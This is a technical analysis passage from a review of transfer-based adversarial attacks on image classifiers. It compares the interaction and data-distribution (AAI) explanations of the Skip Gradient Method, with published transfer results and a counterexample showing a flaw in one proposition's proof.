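The last two assumptions may not hold for SGM. The third largely rules out changes in the ReLUs, but one informal explanation of SGM's success is that such changes make long-path gradients unreliable. The fourth removes the sign function, but SGM's new weights act through that function to reverse the direction in which the attack changes individual pixels.

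SGM's one-step results also conflict with the quadratic approximation. In that approximation, a perturbation raises the surrogate's loss by

∇ℓ · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

FGSM makes the first term as large as the pixel limit allows. If SGM also lowers the second term, it must raise the surrogate's loss less than FGSM does. But at ε = 16, one-step SGM fooled its own surrogates more often than FGSM did. A higher success rate usually, though not always, comes with a higher average loss, so probably either the approximation fails at this perturbation size or SGM does not lower interactions.

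### Cause or accompaniment

Zhang and colleagues explain the correlation through the surrogate's probabilities for the wrong classes. If the surrogate's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack will push the picture towards "dog", which helps little against a target whose second choice is "horse". If the wrong classes have more balanced probabilities, the attack mainly weakens "cat", and this transfers better. Balanced probabilities also lower interaction, according to step 5 above.

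In this argument, balance causes both low interaction and good transfer, so low interaction need not cause transfer. The argument also can't explain SGM's effect on the first step, because SGM leaves the surrogate's probabilities unchanged. It fits ghost networks better, since erosion does change those probabilities.

Low interaction alone does not make a perturbation transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues themselves find that random noise usually has lower interaction than an iterated attack of the same size, yet random noise is a poor attack.

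The case of two classes shows why. Let p be the surrogate's probability for the correct class, and let u be the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. If the ReLUs don't change, the total interaction is

p(1 − p)(u · δ)²

For a perturbation of fixed length, the interaction is largest when δ points along u, the direction of the ordinary gradient attack. Any other direction gives lower interaction, whether it comes from SGM or is chosen at random. A proof that a method lowers interaction in this setting therefore does not show whether the new direction works against other networks.

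The most direct evidence for a causal role comes from attacks that penalise interaction. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average interaction from the loss and ran each attack for 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 16. They reported each attack at its best step, chosen by a validation procedure. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the transfer success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | VGG16 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
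|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.6 | 61.5 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 22.4 |
| PGD with the penalty | 72.3 | 82.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| SGM | 88.2 | 90.2 | 72.7 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| SGM with the penalty | 92.0 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 63.6 |

The penalty adds 20 to 27 points to PGD but only 2 to 7 points to SGM. We would expect this smaller gain if SGM already lowered interactions, although the two methods could overlap for other reasons. SGM without the penalty transfers better to every target than PGD with it. If PGD with the penalty turned out to have lower measured interaction than SGM without it, something other than interaction would have to explain SGM's better transfer.

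The penalty does not always help SGM. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, it raised SGM's success rate on Inception-v3 from 64.7 to 78.8 per cent but lowered it on DenseNet-201 from 98.0 to 94.3.

Besides discouraging cooperation between pixels, the penalty rewards a stronger attack on a partly altered picture. The formula for the average interaction subtracts v(i), the effect of changing cell i alone, and v(all except i), the effect of changing every other cell, so the attacker can lower the average interaction by raising either term. The attack therefore combines gradients from many versions of the picture, which improves transfer in other methods too.

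Zhang and colleagues dropped the classification loss and minimised interaction alone, yet the perturbations, surprisingly, still transferred moderately well. They suggest that these perturbations damage the patterns the network uses to classify the picture. But the objective still contained v(i) and v(all except i), so it rewarded misclassification, which may explain the transfer.

They also sort interactions by order, the number of other pixels that have already changed. High-order interactions are larger and transfer less well. This result doesn't show that gradients along long paths transfer poorly, because order refers to pixels and not to the residual branches that determine path length.

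### Moving a picture away from its class

*Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, by Yao Zhu, Jiacheng Sun and Zhenguo Li, introduced IAA and developed the second account. Networks classify images well when the images resemble their training data, and often fail when they don't. Because different networks learn from similar data, a perturbation that makes an image atypical of its class should cause many of them to misclassify it.

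Their measure is AAI, the alignment between the adversarial attack and an "intrinsic" attack that depends only on the data. Let p(x|y) be the probability density of pictures x in class y. The gradient of its logarithm points towards more typical pictures, so the intrinsic attack moves the opposite way. If d(x) is the attack's direction at x, scaled to length 1, then

AAI = average over classes and pictures of d(x) · (−∇ₓ log p(x|y))

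(Wang and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign in their extended study of SGM, but the second form they give, and their proof, require it.)

Suppose the pictures of a class form a round cloud in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The intrinsic attack at each picture is the arrow from the centre of the cloud to that picture. An attack that moves every picture directly outwards has an AAI of about 1.25, the average distance from the centre. If the attack instead moves every picture in the same direction, its AAI is 0, because it moves as many pictures towards the centre as away from it.

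The density p(x|y) is unknown for real photographs. An experimenter can train a generative model to estimate its gradient, or avoid the density by using integration by parts, which turns AAI into the average divergence of d. The divergence measures how much the attack directions at neighbouring pictures spread apart. To estimate the average divergence, the experimenter draws a random vector r with independent standard normal entries, computes rᵀ(∂d/∂x)r for a real picture, and averages over many vectors and pictures.

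### Proposition 1 and its proof

Wang and colleagues use AAI to explain SGM. Their Proposition 1 says that some γ between 0 and 1 gives an AAI at least as high as the ordinary gradient's, under these conditions:

- The input x has two dimensions.
- The network has one residual block and two outputs, ŷ = x + f(x), with no other layers.
- The attack takes one step and uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ŷ) for the output of the correct class.
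- The squares of the four first derivatives of f sum to at most 1 at every data point.
- At every data point, the second derivatives ∂²f/∂x₁² and ∂²f/∂x₂² are at least 0 and no greater than the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂.

The proof compares γ near 0 with γ equal to 1. As γ approaches 0, the branch disappears from the gradient, and the attack moves every picture of a class in the same direction. AAI then approaches 0, as in the round cloud example. The proof also argues that AAI is at most 0 when γ is 1, so some smaller γ must give an AAI at least as high.

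The calculation at γ = 1 contains an error. The divergence estimate uses two random numbers, one for each input dimension, but the proof uses the first number in both places. It therefore differentiates both components of the direction with respect to x₁, when it should differentiate the second with respect to x₂.

Let h be the amount that the branch adds to the output of the correct class, say class 1, and write its derivatives as h₁, h₂, h₁₁, h₁₂ and h₂₂. Wherever the hinge loss is active, the correct contribution to AAI is

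−γ(h₂₂w₁² − 2h₁₂w₁w₂ + h₁₁w₂²) / |w|³, where w = (1 + γh₁, γh₂)

This can be positive at γ = 1. Suppose the data of both classes lie close to the point (0.5, 0.5) and the branch adds the same amount h to both outputs. The following two choices of h satisfy every condition in the proposition and give these values of AAI:

| γ | h = x₁x₂/2 | h = (x₁ + x₂)²/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | −0.019 |
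| 0.5 | 0.048 | −0.043 |
| 1 | 0.151 | −0.074 |

With the first branch, AAI is highest for the ordinary gradient and every γ below 1 lowers it, so Proposition 1 is false as stated. The proposition holds for the second branch.

The proof ends with a smaller mistake. It finds a range of suitable γ for each data point and takes the union of these ranges, but a γ that suits all the points must lie in their intersection. Averaging AAI over the data before comparing γ = 1 with γ near 0 would fix this step. The first error can't be fixed this way, and the proposition would need a stronger condition on the second derivatives.

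Even where the conclusion holds, it provides little support for SGM. It doesn't identify the best γ. In the second example, AAI is highest at γ = 0, where the attack ignores the differences between pictures of the same class, but transfer from real ResNets peaked at about 0.2. The model also has only one block, so its paths have length 0 or 1, and it can't be used to compare short paths with long ones.

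Wang and colleagues call this only one type of explanation, for a specific setting, and refer to their experiments for verification. But those experiments measure success rates, not whether SGM raises AAI on a real network. The nearest practical evidence is that IAA, which aims to increase AAI, transfers better than SGM. IAA both weakens the residual branches and smooths the ReLUs, so its success does not show that weaker branches alone raise AAI.

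### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The two accounts are more closely related than their definitions suggest. For a single step of length η along the ordinary gradient, both depend on the second derivatives of the loss:

total interaction = η² dᵀHd

contribution to AAI = (tr H − dᵀHd) / ‖∇ℓ‖

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures in a full set of perpendicular directions. Interaction therefore measures curvature along the attack, while AAI measures curvature perpendicular to it. If tr H and the gradient's size stay the same, lowering interaction raises AAI. Zhang and colleagues also derive, under their own assumptions, that Zhu, Sun and Li's attack lowers interaction.

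The accounts can conflict when a method reduces curvature in every direction. If the surrogate's loss were exactly linear, interaction would be zero, which is favourable under the first account. AAI, the second account's measure, would also be zero, no better than for an attack that moves every picture in the same direction. With two classes and fixed ReLUs, the simplest setting for the interaction proofs, all the curvature lies along the gradient, so AAI is zero whatever the surrogate's parameters and can't be used to compare surrogates.

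Neither account predicts that transfer should peak at an intermediate γ. The analogy with dropout suggests that weaker residual gradients always mean less interaction, and Proposition 1 compares γ = 1 only with values near 0. An experimenter could measure interaction and AAI on ResNet-152 at γ = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, with perturbations of equal size. If interaction kept falling below γ = 0.2 while transfer became worse, low interaction could not by itself explain SGM's success. The same would be true of high AAI if AAI kept rising over that range.

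Independent researchers would be well placed to make these measurements, because Yisen Wang co-wrote both studies of SGM and both papers on interactions.
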